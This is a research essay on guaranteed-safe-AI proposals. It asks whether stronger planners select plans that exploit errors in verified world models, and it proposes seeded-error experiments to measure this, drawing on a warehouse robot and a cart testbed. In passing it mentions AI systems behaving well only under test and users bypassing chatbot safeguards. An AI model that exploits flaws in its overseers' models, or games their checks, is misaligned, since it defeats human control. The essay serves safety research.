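# Experiments that could test whether stronger planners break verified world models

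## The safety guarantee and the dispute about it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems with mathematical proof. The builders let the AI act only on plans that a separate program has proved safe, using a mathematical description of the world in which the plans will run. They do not try to work out the AI's intentions or make its inner workings transparent. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family and its common structure. The paper's seventeen authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

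Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to follow the example of civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges that Americans and others built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

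The structure has three components besides the AI. A *world model* is a mathematical description, written or learned, of what happens after each possible action. A *safety specification* states formally which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a program that checks whether a plan meets the specification according to the world model. If the plan passes, the verifier issues a *certificate*, which may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The AI system acts as the *planner*, and its plans take effect only after the verifier approves them. Nobody has to trust the planner for this to work. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and a person can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code.

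### One plan and its certificate

For example, a warehouse robot might carry parts across a hall with a marked zone at the end of one aisle where people walk. Under the safety specification, no part of the robot may cross the zone's line. The world model records where the shelves stand, how fast the robot drives and how quickly it slows on each stretch of floor. On plain concrete it brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared. A strip near the loading door has an anti-slip coating, where the engineers measured 2 metres per second squared and entered that figure in the model.

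The planner has to deliver parts quickly. It proposes a route over the coated strip at 2 metres per second, braking 1.2 metres before the line. The verifier computes the stopping distance as the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 metre, so the robot halts 20 centimetres short of the line. The rest of the route keeps clear of the zone too. The verifier issues a certificate and the robot sets off.

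But the engineers took their measurement on a dry day. When rain blows in through the door, the strip grips no better than concrete, the stopping distance becomes 4 / (2 × 1.25) = 1.6 metres, and the robot stops 40 centimetres inside the zone. The proof's conclusion follows from the model, but the model is wrong about the *true environment*, the system it describes. A certificate for a plan that violates the specification in the true environment is a *false certificate*.

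A later safeguard can prevent harm even when the certificate is false. For example, a monitor might detect early in the braking that the robot is slowing too little and apply a second brake in time. If no safeguard stops the plan before harm occurs, it is an *undetected unsafe plan*.

The proposal's own definition already limits the guarantee to the world model. Engineers who build such systems attach the same condition. *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes a planner for robot tasks with a formal verifier that labels each candidate plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. The guarantee of validity does not cover omissions in the symbolic model or failures of perception and physical execution. Games allow a clearer test because the true rules are available for comparison. In one experiment in *Algebraic World Model* (2026), the experimenters put errors into the rules of a game model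 and gave an AI agent a machine-checked proof of impossibility that was valid under the faulty rules but could be wrong about the actual game.

Dalrymple and colleagues express the dependence as a formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe over n steps, the plan should stay safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a plan of a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, and about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. Finding ε is hard because it has to bound the error on the steps the planner actually takes, and an average over randomly chosen steps does not provide that bound.

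### Sound models and the levels of rigour

The proponents' main remedy is to make the model deliberately vague. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature is below 50. That prediction can be true without being exact, and it may be enough to prove safety. Specialists in formal methods call such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that its predicted outcomes always include what really happens but may include much more.

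In the warehouse, the engineers could replace the single figure for the coated strip with a range, from 1 to 2 metres per second squared. The robot might then need anywhere from 1 to 2 metres to stop. The verifier would reject the plan because some of those stopping points lie inside the zone. A new plan that slows the robot to 1.5 metres per second before the braking point would pass, because the robot would need at most 1.125 metres to stop. That plan would also be safe in the rain, which the model's builders had not considered.

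A wider range makes the robot slower. If the range reaches down to 0.1 metres per second squared, the robot has to creep towards the braking point at about half a metre per second. If the model includes the possibility of no grip, the verifier cannot approve any movement towards the zone, and the guarantee is sound but useless, or "vacuous" in formal-methods terms. A useful model therefore has to be wide enough to include what actually happens and narrow enough to let the planner act. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can build one for a complicated setting.

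People are the obvious difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and readable by humans. They suggest *nondeterminism* instead, in which the model lists a set of things that each person might do and the verifier must check the plan against all of them. This is feasible for the warehouse, because the model can allow a worker to walk in any direction at any moment, up to some maximum speed, without using any psychology. It is much harder to specify a set that contains every way a reader might react to a persuasive message. Ammann accepts this and does not recommend the approach for chatbots.

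The 2024 paper sorts world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. The warehouse examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | World model | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A driving policy trained on old routes |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the robot's next camera images |
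| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models of their own | Learned braking behaviour, compared with textbook friction |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | Braking equations that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A braking range derived from mechanics |
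| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller sends no drive command while the stop button is down" |

Levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model, level 0 because nobody has written the assumptions down and level 5 because the property depends so little on the world that it doesn't need one. One system can mix levels, with strict models for its sensors and looser ones for the people around it. When a setting is too complex for engineers to model by hand and a machine has to write or learn the model, Dalrymple and colleagues mostly expect level 2 or 3, and level 4 only after further checks. The false certificate in the example came from a level 3 model. Experts had read every line of it and saw nothing wrong with the one about the coating.

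### Can anyone build such a model?

Andrew Dickson, one of the most detailed critics, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that the physical world is not one. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal tools on a computer system that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proofs covered only the system's design, so they did not rule out a defective transistor, let alone a failed landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Guarantees would be even harder to obtain for the dangers that worry AI researchers most. Dickson estimates that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for twenty minutes. Measuring the starting state would also be difficult, since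 a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that guarantees about the physical world will at best concern rough approximations over short periods.

The biological example is a weaker objection than it seems, because a sound model does not have to reproduce the whole body. Ammann answers that one could check whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, and reject every virus that might get in. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, since overapproximation usually rules out some safe cases. Whether it would catch every dangerous sequence depends on the biology, and the critics are right that conservatism alone does not settle this. An overapproximation covers the uncertainties its builders thought of and any others that happen to fall within the same range, but it does not cover a mechanism of harm that is missing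 from the model altogether.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software testing tool Hypothesis, accepts formal verification as one of several methods. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds objects that the architecture moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, much of which is unknown. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Elsewhere, Hatfield-Dodds has called it risible to claim that sound, non-vacuous models are feasible, and has complained that advocates stick to well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility but justify the work's importance by the need for rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI.

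That complaint is partly fair. The 2024 paper lists applications ranging from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. Ammann has since narrowed the scope to scientifically well-understood domains that are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

A second line of criticism would apply even to a model that is right almost everywhere. A planner looks for the best plan, and a plan can look best because the model is wrong about it. On concrete, the warehouse robot would have had to brake 1.6 metres before the line. According to the model, it could brake later on the coated strip and save time, so the search for a fast route led to the one figure that was too optimistic. A cruder planner that sent the robot down the widest aisle at walking pace would never have relied on that figure. Choosing a plan because the world model is wrong about it in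 the plan's favour is called *model exploitation*, and search can produce it without any hostile intent.

Researchers on learned world models now treat this as an ordinary hazard. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a related problem with the *acceptance test*, the check a model must pass before anyone plans with it. A test on random play covers common situations but can miss the rare ones that a competent planner heads for.

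Dalrymple and colleagues make much the same argument about other parts of the system. They warn that a safety specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is a strong optimiser, because a proxy for harm that works in normal situations can stop matching real harm once something optimises against it. They also reject testing as a basis for safety, partly because an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Both arguments also apply to the world model if engineers have only tested it.

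### The proponents' answer

The reply rests first on soundness. If the model's set of possible outcomes always includes what actually happens, and the verifier checks every outcome in that set, then it will never certify a plan that violates the specification, however long the planner searches. A stronger planner would only find faster routes. Critics can accept this logic, but they deny that real models will be sound everywhere a strong planner can reach.

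Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI becomes dangerous in the way people fear most, by reliably carrying out complicated plans. Such plans succeed only with good predictions about the world. But this shows only that the AI would have a good model, perhaps buried in its own workings, while the architecture needs one that people can write down and audit. Model exploitation would do the most harm where these two models differ.

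The proponents' broader point is harder to dismiss. Every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, any of which may be false. A world model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so outsiders can challenge them and a program can check them against events as they happen. The proponents plan to use such *runtime monitors*, with a backup controller that takes over when predictions fail. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if one believed in the guarantee. That seems too quick, since the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which is a good reason to keep checking the model.

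Progress in AI has brought the two sides closer to agreeing on where the guarantee is weakest. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. AI agents now produce machine-checked proofs, and Ammann notes in the May 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit carefully.

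### The missing demonstration

Hatfield-Dodds has dismissed the agenda as vaporware, but added that he would very much welcome a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet, and that no amount of detailed argument could substitute for one. This demand is reasonable because both sides can explain any example after the fact, and neither can establish by argument how often a strong planner would in practice find a flaw in a carefully built model.

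The most prominent attempt at a demonstration has changed direction. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. The programme originally aimed to show AI working under quantitative guarantees in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment or operations. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for a proof of concept. ARIA has since cancelled the planned second phase of cyber-physical applications, though the first-phase projects will run to completion. It is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, which also reports the cancellation. Innovate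 UK Business Connect's *ARIA* says the call for proposals sought "blue teams" to build verified defences and a "red team" to attack them with AI tools.

That will be a serious test of certificates against a strong searcher. In an American defence programme, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, have already withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But a model of how a program runs can be far more accurate than a model of a hall with people in it. Success with firewalls would confirm the method where critics already accept it most, but would leave open whether it works in harder settings.

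Even a physical demonstration in which nothing went wrong would answer only part of the criticism. It would show that one planner, searching as hard as it did, found no fatal error in one model. The critics' prediction is about what happens when someone connects a better planner to the same model and verifier. *Planner strength* means how hard or how well a planner searches, measured by a stated quantity such as the number of candidate plans it considers. An experiment has to vary that quantity, hold the rest of the system fixed, and compare the certified plans with what happens in the true environment. The comparison would show whether, and by how much, the rate of undetected unsafe plans rises with planner strength.

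## What theory predicts as planners grow stronger

Both sides of the dispute have to accept that the rate of false certificates is zero at every planner strength if the world model is a sound overapproximation in every state the planner can reach and the specification and verifier are correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues reduce soundness to a condition on single steps. When the world moves one step from one state to another, each state has a translation in the model's terms. In a sound model, the outcomes predicted from the first translated state always cover the second. If this holds at every step, it holds for plans of any length.

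The condition "every state the planner can reach" becomes harder to meet as planners improve, because a better planner can reach more states. In the warehouse example, the wider braking range would not cover a patch of spilled oil behind the loading door. The model is sound for practical purposes as long as no planner sends the robot there, but it stops being sound once a planner finds a shortcut behind the door. The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires conservative overapproximation only where it is feasible, so its proponents expect some models to fall short, and the dispute is about those models.

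The specification can also be flawed, and *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes this failure from errors in the model. For example, a robot might stay out of the marked zone but park in front of a fire exit that the specification doesn't cover. The model predicted the outcome correctly and the certificate is true, so an experiment on model exploitation must not count such plans.

### Selection among certified plans

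Now suppose the model is slightly wrong, so that 0.1 per cent of the plans that pass the verifier would violate the specification in the true environment. The planner independently draws N certified plans and executes the one with the best predicted value, which in the warehouse is the shortest delivery time. How often it executes an unsafe plan depends on how the model's error affects that prediction.

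At one extreme, the error that hides the danger also makes the plan look better than every safe plan. The dry-weather braking figure came close to this, since it both hid the overrun and shortened the predicted trip. In the extreme case, the planner picks an unsafe plan whenever its candidates include one. Each candidate is safe with probability 0.999, so all N are safe with probability 0.999^N, and the planner picks an unsafe one with probability 1 − 0.999^N. With the same model and verifier throughout, that probability is about 1 per cent for 10 candidates, 9.5 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000.

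An error can also have no effect on a plan's predicted value. If the model places a shelf a few centimetres from its real position, and routes past that shelf look no faster than others, a planner that chooses the fastest route is no more likely to pass the shelf than one that chooses at random. The rate therefore stays at 0.1 per cent however many candidates the planner draws. An error that hides a danger but makes the plan look slow is even less of a worry, because a planner that compares many plans will hardly ever choose such a plan.

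The same arithmetic applies to language models that generate N answers and submit one that a checker accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives exact formulas for this. If the system submits an accepted answer at random, the share of accepted answers that are right does not depend on N. If it submits the highest-scoring answer, its accuracy converges, as N grows, to the share of right answers at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average. On a set of competition mathematics problems, picking the highest score gave the right answer 86 to 93 per cent of the time, against about 81 per cent for selection by AI judges. On graduate-level science questions, the same rule was right about 43 per cent of the time, which was worse than asking one judge once. A planner uses predicted value as its score, so the outcome depends on how many of the highest-scoring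 plans rank there because of an error.

Decision analysts know a milder form of this as the *optimizer's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with a random error of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than the estimate. With thirty options, the gap is about 2.

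The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ more in true value. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their article, which replaced figures that had been too low, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and to 0.07 when they lie three apart. This helps strong planners less, because late in a long search the remaining candidates tend to be numerous and nearly equal in merit, so errors in the estimates have the most influence on which one is chosen.

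A delivery that takes 70 seconds when the model predicted 60 is disappointing but harmless. The optimizer's curse becomes a safety problem only when the same error makes a plan look better than it is and hides a safety violation. Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and pulling harder when the estimate is noisier. A planner could discount suspiciously good predictions in the same way, but this requires knowing roughly how large the model's errors can get, and critics doubt that anyone knows this.

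How large the errors can get also determines how fast selection goes wrong. Researchers study this as Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps between measure and goal are. If the gap follows a bell curve, selection weakens the link between measure and goal only slowly. If it follows a power law, in which huge errors are rare but not negligibly so, the link can turn negative, and pushing the measure higher makes the real outcome worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that in many such heavy-tailed cases, optimising ends up no better than not optimising at all. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the usual assumption that error and goal are independent, and finds that the outcome also depends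 on how the two are related.

If a simulator's friction value is off by a tenth, the error is mild because it can make a plan look better by only a limited amount. Letting a robot arm pass through the corner of a table is a dangerous error, because a plan that uses this impossible move may score higher than every physically possible plan.

### The per-step bound

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of a model error at each step, is mathematically correct. The probability that the model is right at all n steps is the product of the probabilities that it is right at each step, given that it was right at every earlier step. If each factor is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, even if the steps are not independent. But each factor must be conditional on the plan the planner chose and on everything that led to that choice.

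Suppose the engineers estimate the model's per-step error rate, ε, by running random plans, and find it is one in a million. A plan of a thousand steps then goes wrong with probability 0.1 per cent, the figure in the selection example. If the planner picks the best of 1,000 such plans, and errors make plans look better than they are, the chosen plan goes wrong 63 per cent of the time. Without selection, a per-step error rate of one in a thousand would give the same result, so choosing among 1,000 candidates has in effect multiplied ε by 1,000.

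The chosen plan is one of the N candidates, so it is at most N times as likely to be unsafe as an average candidate. This bound supports the proponents' case. Engineers can allow for the added risk if they know that the planner will draw at most 1,000 plans from the distribution they tested. To keep the risk at 0.1 per cent, they need a per-step error of one in a billion, which is a severe but finite requirement.

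The allowance fails for planners that use earlier results to choose which plans to try next. The *cross-entropy method*, a common search procedure, samples a batch of plans, keeps those with the best predicted values and draws the next batch around them. After a few rounds, the plans come from a distribution that nobody tested. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured a success rate that peaked early in such a search and then fell. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) includes this problem in a bound on how far a planner can fall short of the best possible one. One term in the bound can be large when the two planners differ on actions that have little support in the training data, even if the model does well on that data.

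A good average is also little comfort because the effect of an error depends on where it is. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) used a program to check causal arguments against a diagram of what influences what. One missing arrow could reverse the verdict on an argument even when the diagram as a whole scored as nearly perfect, while a wrong arrow elsewhere made no difference. The same applies to a world model with one wrong entry among a million correct ones.

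*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) analyses how errors accumulate in AI systems that repeatedly select improved versions of themselves. Three independent chances to accept a bad candidate, each with probability one quarter, give a 37/64 (58 per cent) probability of accepting at least one. A separate error bound for each choice, conditional on the history, would be enough to control this risk, because one can add the bounds and keep the total small.

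Some verifiers issue statistical certificates, estimated from a finite number of trials. Their acceptance threshold has to rise as planners consider more candidates, but only slowly. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) shows that if the threshold grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of candidates, the verifier will almost certainly accept a worthless one eventually. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7 and that of a million about 14, so a planner that considers a million candidates instead of a thousand needs a threshold only about twice as high. A higher threshold protects against bad luck in the trials, but not against errors in the world model. If the trials run inside a faulty model, running more of them will reproduce the fault with greater confidence.

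### Specifications that a plan can fully satisfy

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a counterpoint to the argument from selection. To reduce optimisation pressure, they require a safety specification that a plan can satisfy completely. A score can always go higher, so a planner maximising it will keep exploiting the model's errors. But if the specification is "stay out of the zone", a route that keeps the robot out satisfies it fully, and further search cannot satisfy it any better.

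That removes the pressure on the specification, but the planner usually has a task as well. The warehouse robot ran over the line because it was optimising for speed. Removing the pressure on the specification therefore helps only if the task also has an end point. If the instruction is "deliver the part within three minutes", the planner can stop at the first certified route that meets the deadline, and the chance that its plan is flawed stays at 0.1 per cent. The planner keeps comparing routes if it is told to "deliver the part as fast as possible", so the 0.999^N calculation applies.

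Stopping early does not remove every kind of selection either. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that an answer is more likely to be wrong if a checker accepts it only after many failed attempts. For example, a verifier might pass every safe plan and 1 per cent of unsafe ones. On an easy task where half of the planner's proposals are safe, about 1 per cent of the accepted plans are unsafe. On a hard task where only one proposal in a thousand is safe, about 91 per cent of the accepted plans are unsafe, because the verifier passes about ten unsafe plans for every safe one.

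A planner will almost never get a plan accepted on the hard task in one attempt, but almost always will in a thousand. If half of all tasks are easy and half hard, the unsafe share of accepted plans rises from about 3 per cent with one attempt to 10 per cent with ten and 46 per cent with a thousand, even though the planner takes the first plan that passes and never ranks plans. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports that, for programs checked by unit tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten once a wrong program that passed the tests carried a penalty, even when computing was free.

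Full satisfiability therefore helps less on the tasks where a powerful AI is most valuable, which are those where safe plans are scarce and a merely adequate plan is not enough.

### A theorem on imperfect models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, has a title that suggests it proves the critics' claim. The paper studies *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each state. The value J of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ determines how much less, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter.

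Two models T and T′ of the same environment are *exploitable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways:

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T′ is the world model and T the true environment, a planner that trusts T′ will prefer π′ although π is really better.

The main result, Corollary 1, applies to any set of policies that includes some policy and all small variations on it. On such a set, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof compares the directions of change that raise predicted value fastest under each model. If these directions differ at some policy, some small change to it raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If the directions agree throughout a region, the algebraic form of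 the value function makes the two rankings agree everywhere.

The result still holds when only policies within a fixed margin of the best are considered, however small the margin, and when only nearly deterministic policies are considered. For finite lists of policies, no general rule is known. The paper gives a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, but it gives no condition for identifying such cases in advance.

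The result is less dramatic than the title suggests. If two rankings differ, either they order some pair of policies oppositely, or one ties a pair that the other separates. The theorem rules out differences only in ties, so at least one pair must be reversed. But it sets no minimum size for the reversal, so the two policies might differ in value by a millionth.

A second definition deals with size. Two models are exploitable beyond a tolerance t if each prefers its own favourite by more than t. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any single action in any state, measured as *total variation distance*: the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event. Then no reversal larger than t can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

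H(t, δ) = ½ [ (1 + t) + √((1 − t)² + 4t/δ) ].

The paper calls H the safe horizon. If the tolerance is 1, which is the maximum reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. A model a hundred times as accurate supports planning only about ten times as far ahead. Planning a thousand steps ahead requires a δ of about one in a million.

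The bound is tight. For example, a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and it has two buttons. One is harmless, and the other breaks the machine with probability δ at each press. The model swaps the two. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, always pressing the harmless button is worth 11 and always pressing the other is worth 10, so the model's mistake loses exactly 1. Most errors do less damage relative to the bound. In one of the paper's examples, with a horizon of 10, the bound allowed a reversal of up to 8.8, and the largest actual reversal was 0.66.

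Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI's output for a limited time, after which the system has to pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Such short horizons help with errors that build up gradually, but they do little about a mistake that can cause harm in a single step.

### Rankings and safety constraints

Even a large reversal does not by itself make a certificate false. If one route is two seconds faster than another in the model but slower in the true environment, a robot that takes it arrives late, though both routes may stay well clear of the zone. A certificate can also be false without any reversal. If the model underestimates every stopping distance by 30 centimetres but gets every delivery time right, it ranks all routes correctly and so is not exploitable in the paper's sense. Yet every plan that stops 20 centimetres short of the line in the model actually ends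 10 centimetres inside it.

If the reward includes a penalty for every constraint violation, the theorem implies that there are two policies whose risks the model ranks in the wrong order. However, a certificate concerns whether a plan's risk is below a limit, and the model can rank two plans wrongly while still placing each on the correct side of that limit. The theorem also does not show whether a planner would find such a pair, or how often.

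The theorem also covers models that give one probability for each outcome, not the ranges that the proponents prefer. Ranges that contain the true probabilities yield a valid certificate whether or not a given model within them ranks policies correctly.

The quantity δ bears on safety more directly than the theorem does. If no prediction is off by more than δ, the chance of a violation within n steps differs between the model and the true environment by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 0.0001 and 101 steps, that is about 1 per cent. This bound holds for every planner, however strong, because δ limits the error for every action in every state. A verifier that limits the predicted risk to 0.1 per cent would then limit the true risk to about 1.1 per cent.

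The ceiling is hard to obtain for the same reason. The warehouse model predicted with certainty that the robot would stop short of the line, but in the rain the robot was certain not to. This makes δ equal to 1 at that spot and therefore for the whole model, because δ is set by the largest error. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 then shrinks to two steps. The mathematics works better for models that are slightly wrong everywhere than for models with the local, total errors that worry critics.

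### The curves that theory allows

Theory therefore does not predict a single relation between planner strength and the rate of false certificates. The table gives that rate for a planner that executes the best of N certified plans, under different assumptions about the errors. In every row except the first, 0.1 per cent of certified plans are unsafe before the planner selects one.

| Assumption | N = 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
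|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is sound wherever the planner can go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors do not affect predicted value | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| An error adds one standard deviation to a plan's predicted value | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3% |
| An error lifts a plan above all safe ones | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| The same, but only one task in five contains such errors | 0.1% | 1% | 7.9% | 20% | 20% |

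The curve is flat at zero for a sound model, and flat above zero when errors are unrelated to the planner's objective. It rises when errors make the plans they affect look better than they are. In the third row, which assumes that predicted values follow a bell curve, the rate rises slowly, reaching only 7 or 8 per cent even with a million candidates. A heavy-tailed error distribution brings the result closer to the fourth row.

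A rising curve levels off if some tasks contain no flaws. In the last row, four tasks in five have none, so more search cannot raise the rate above 20 per cent. The curve also levels off when flawed and safe plans tie for the highest predicted value, for instance because several routes all reach the robot's top speed. By Iyengar's formula, the rate then settles at the share of flawed plans among the tied plans.

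The curve can also fall if a stronger planner makes better proposals. In experiments with language models that write code, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs passed a fixed set of tests more often, with the rate rising from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs which passed were wrong less often when a stronger model had written them. These findings can both hold. Suppose a weak planner makes unsafe proposals 80 per cent of the time and the verifier passes 2 per cent of those, while a strong planner makes them 10 per cent of the time and the verifier passes 30 per cent. If every safe plan passes, the unsafe share of accepted plans falls from about 7 to about 3 per cent, but the number of unsafe plans accepted per hundred proposals rises from 1.6 to 3.

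A sudden jump requires an error that weaker planners cannot reach at all. If a flaw appears only after a particular sequence of twelve moves, a planner that looks eleven moves ahead will never reach it, while one that looks twelve moves ahead may reach it close to 100 per cent of the time. The relevant strength here is horizon or skill, because drawing more candidates from a short-sighted planner would never reveal the flaw.

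If the flaw is rare, a failure rate that rises smoothly as planners grow stronger can look like a sudden jump, or like safety. Suppose one plan in a million is unsafe, and the model's error makes it score higher than any safe plan. A planner that picks the best of 1,000 candidates will then choose an unsafe plan 0.1 per cent of the time, and one that picks the best of a million will do so 63 per cent of the time. An experiment that stopped at 1,000 candidates and ran a few hundred trials would probably record no unsafe choices.

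## Building certified models with seeded errors

Experimenters who put an error into the world model do not have to wait for a rare failure to occur by chance. They know the location and size of this *seeded error* and can count how often a planner's search reaches it. Between trials, they can make the error rarer or increase the reward it appears to offer.

The experimenters start with an exact simulator, a program whose rules fully determine what happens. It serves as the true environment, so they can check whether a plan was safe without measuring the physical world. They copy the program and change one thing in the copy, which becomes the world model. The planner and the verifier work only with the copy. The experimenters then run each certified plan in the original simulator to see whether its certificate was false. An unchanged copy serves as a control, because any false certificate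 issued for a plan made with it must come from a bug in the verifier or the test equipment.

The change has to affect something the specification covers, so in the warehouse a wrong figure for loading times would not do.

### Four kinds of seeded error

The simplest seeded error is an omitted rule. The experimenters delete part of the program, such as the line that makes the coated strip slippery in the rain. Engineers call the missing part an omitted *mode* when it is a whole regime with its own behaviour. Another seeded error is a wrong constant, which changes a number but leaves every rule in place.

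An uncertainty range can also be too narrow. If the model lets the robot's braking vary from 1.5 to 2 metres per second squared, the verifier allows for a stopping distance of up to 1.33 metres from a speed of 2 metres per second. On the wet strip, where braking drops to 1.25, the robot needs 1.6 metres to stop.

An abstraction can merge safe and unsafe states. For example, a model might divide the floor into one-metre squares and record only which square the robot is in. A square that straddles the zone's boundary contains both safe and unsafe positions. The seeded error is to label the whole square safe, when a sound model would treat it as unsafe.

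| Seeded error | Size | Rarity | Distance from the goal | When it flatters the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted rule | Extra stopping distance in the rain | Share of random runs that brake on the wet strip | Detour needed to reach the strip | The strip lies on a shortcut |
| Wrong constant | Percentage error in the braking figure | Share of runs with hard braking | How close to the line the delivery point is | The figure is too high |
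| Range too narrow | Gap between the end of the range and the true worst case | How often the true value falls outside | How close to the line the robot must brake | The missing values are the bad ones |
| Merged states | Width of the unsafe part of the square | Number of mislabelled squares | Distance from those squares to the delivery point | The fastest route crosses them |

Wrong constants are the least informative errors for this dispute, because the proponents use ranges to allow for them. Omitted rules and ranges that are too narrow are directly relevant to the critics' claim that even a cautious model leaves something out.

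To isolate model exploitation, experimenters can seed the same error about a slippery strip in two places. The strip lies on a shortcut in one version and on a detour that no fast route uses in the other. It is equally dangerous in both, but only the error on the shortcut makes a plan look better. If stronger planners produce more false certificates only in the shortcut version, the likely cause is that they select plans that exploit the error.

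### A cart and a missing wall

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, built the closest existing testbed. A simulated cart starts near position 0 on a line, and a controller pushes it left or right for 80 steps. The cart earns about 0.3 per step at position −6 or further left. It would earn about 1 per step at position 12 or beyond, but a wall in the way brings it to a complete stop.

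The world model, which Aguilar Martín calls *blind*, is the same program without the wall. Away from the wall, it matches the simulator to the last digit.

At each step the planner tries about 200 sequences of pushes in its model, looking 40 steps ahead, and carries out the first push of the best sequence. With the correct model it goes left and earns 17.77 on average. With the blind model it drives right, hits the wall and stays there until the run ends, because at every step the model predicts that the next push will carry the cart through. With the wall at position 8, it earns 0.02 on average.

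For the acceptance test, the tester runs the simulator N times with random pushes and accepts the model if its predictions match at every step. A blind model fails only if some run hits the wall. If each run does so with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that all N runs miss the wall is

(1 − r)ᴺ.

Moving the wall away from the start makes r smaller. The table gives the formula's results for the values of r that Aguilar Martín measured on 30,000 random runs for each wall position.

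| Wall position | Random runs that hit it (r) | Blind model passes with N = 40 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 1.1% | under 0.001% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 32% | 0.001% |
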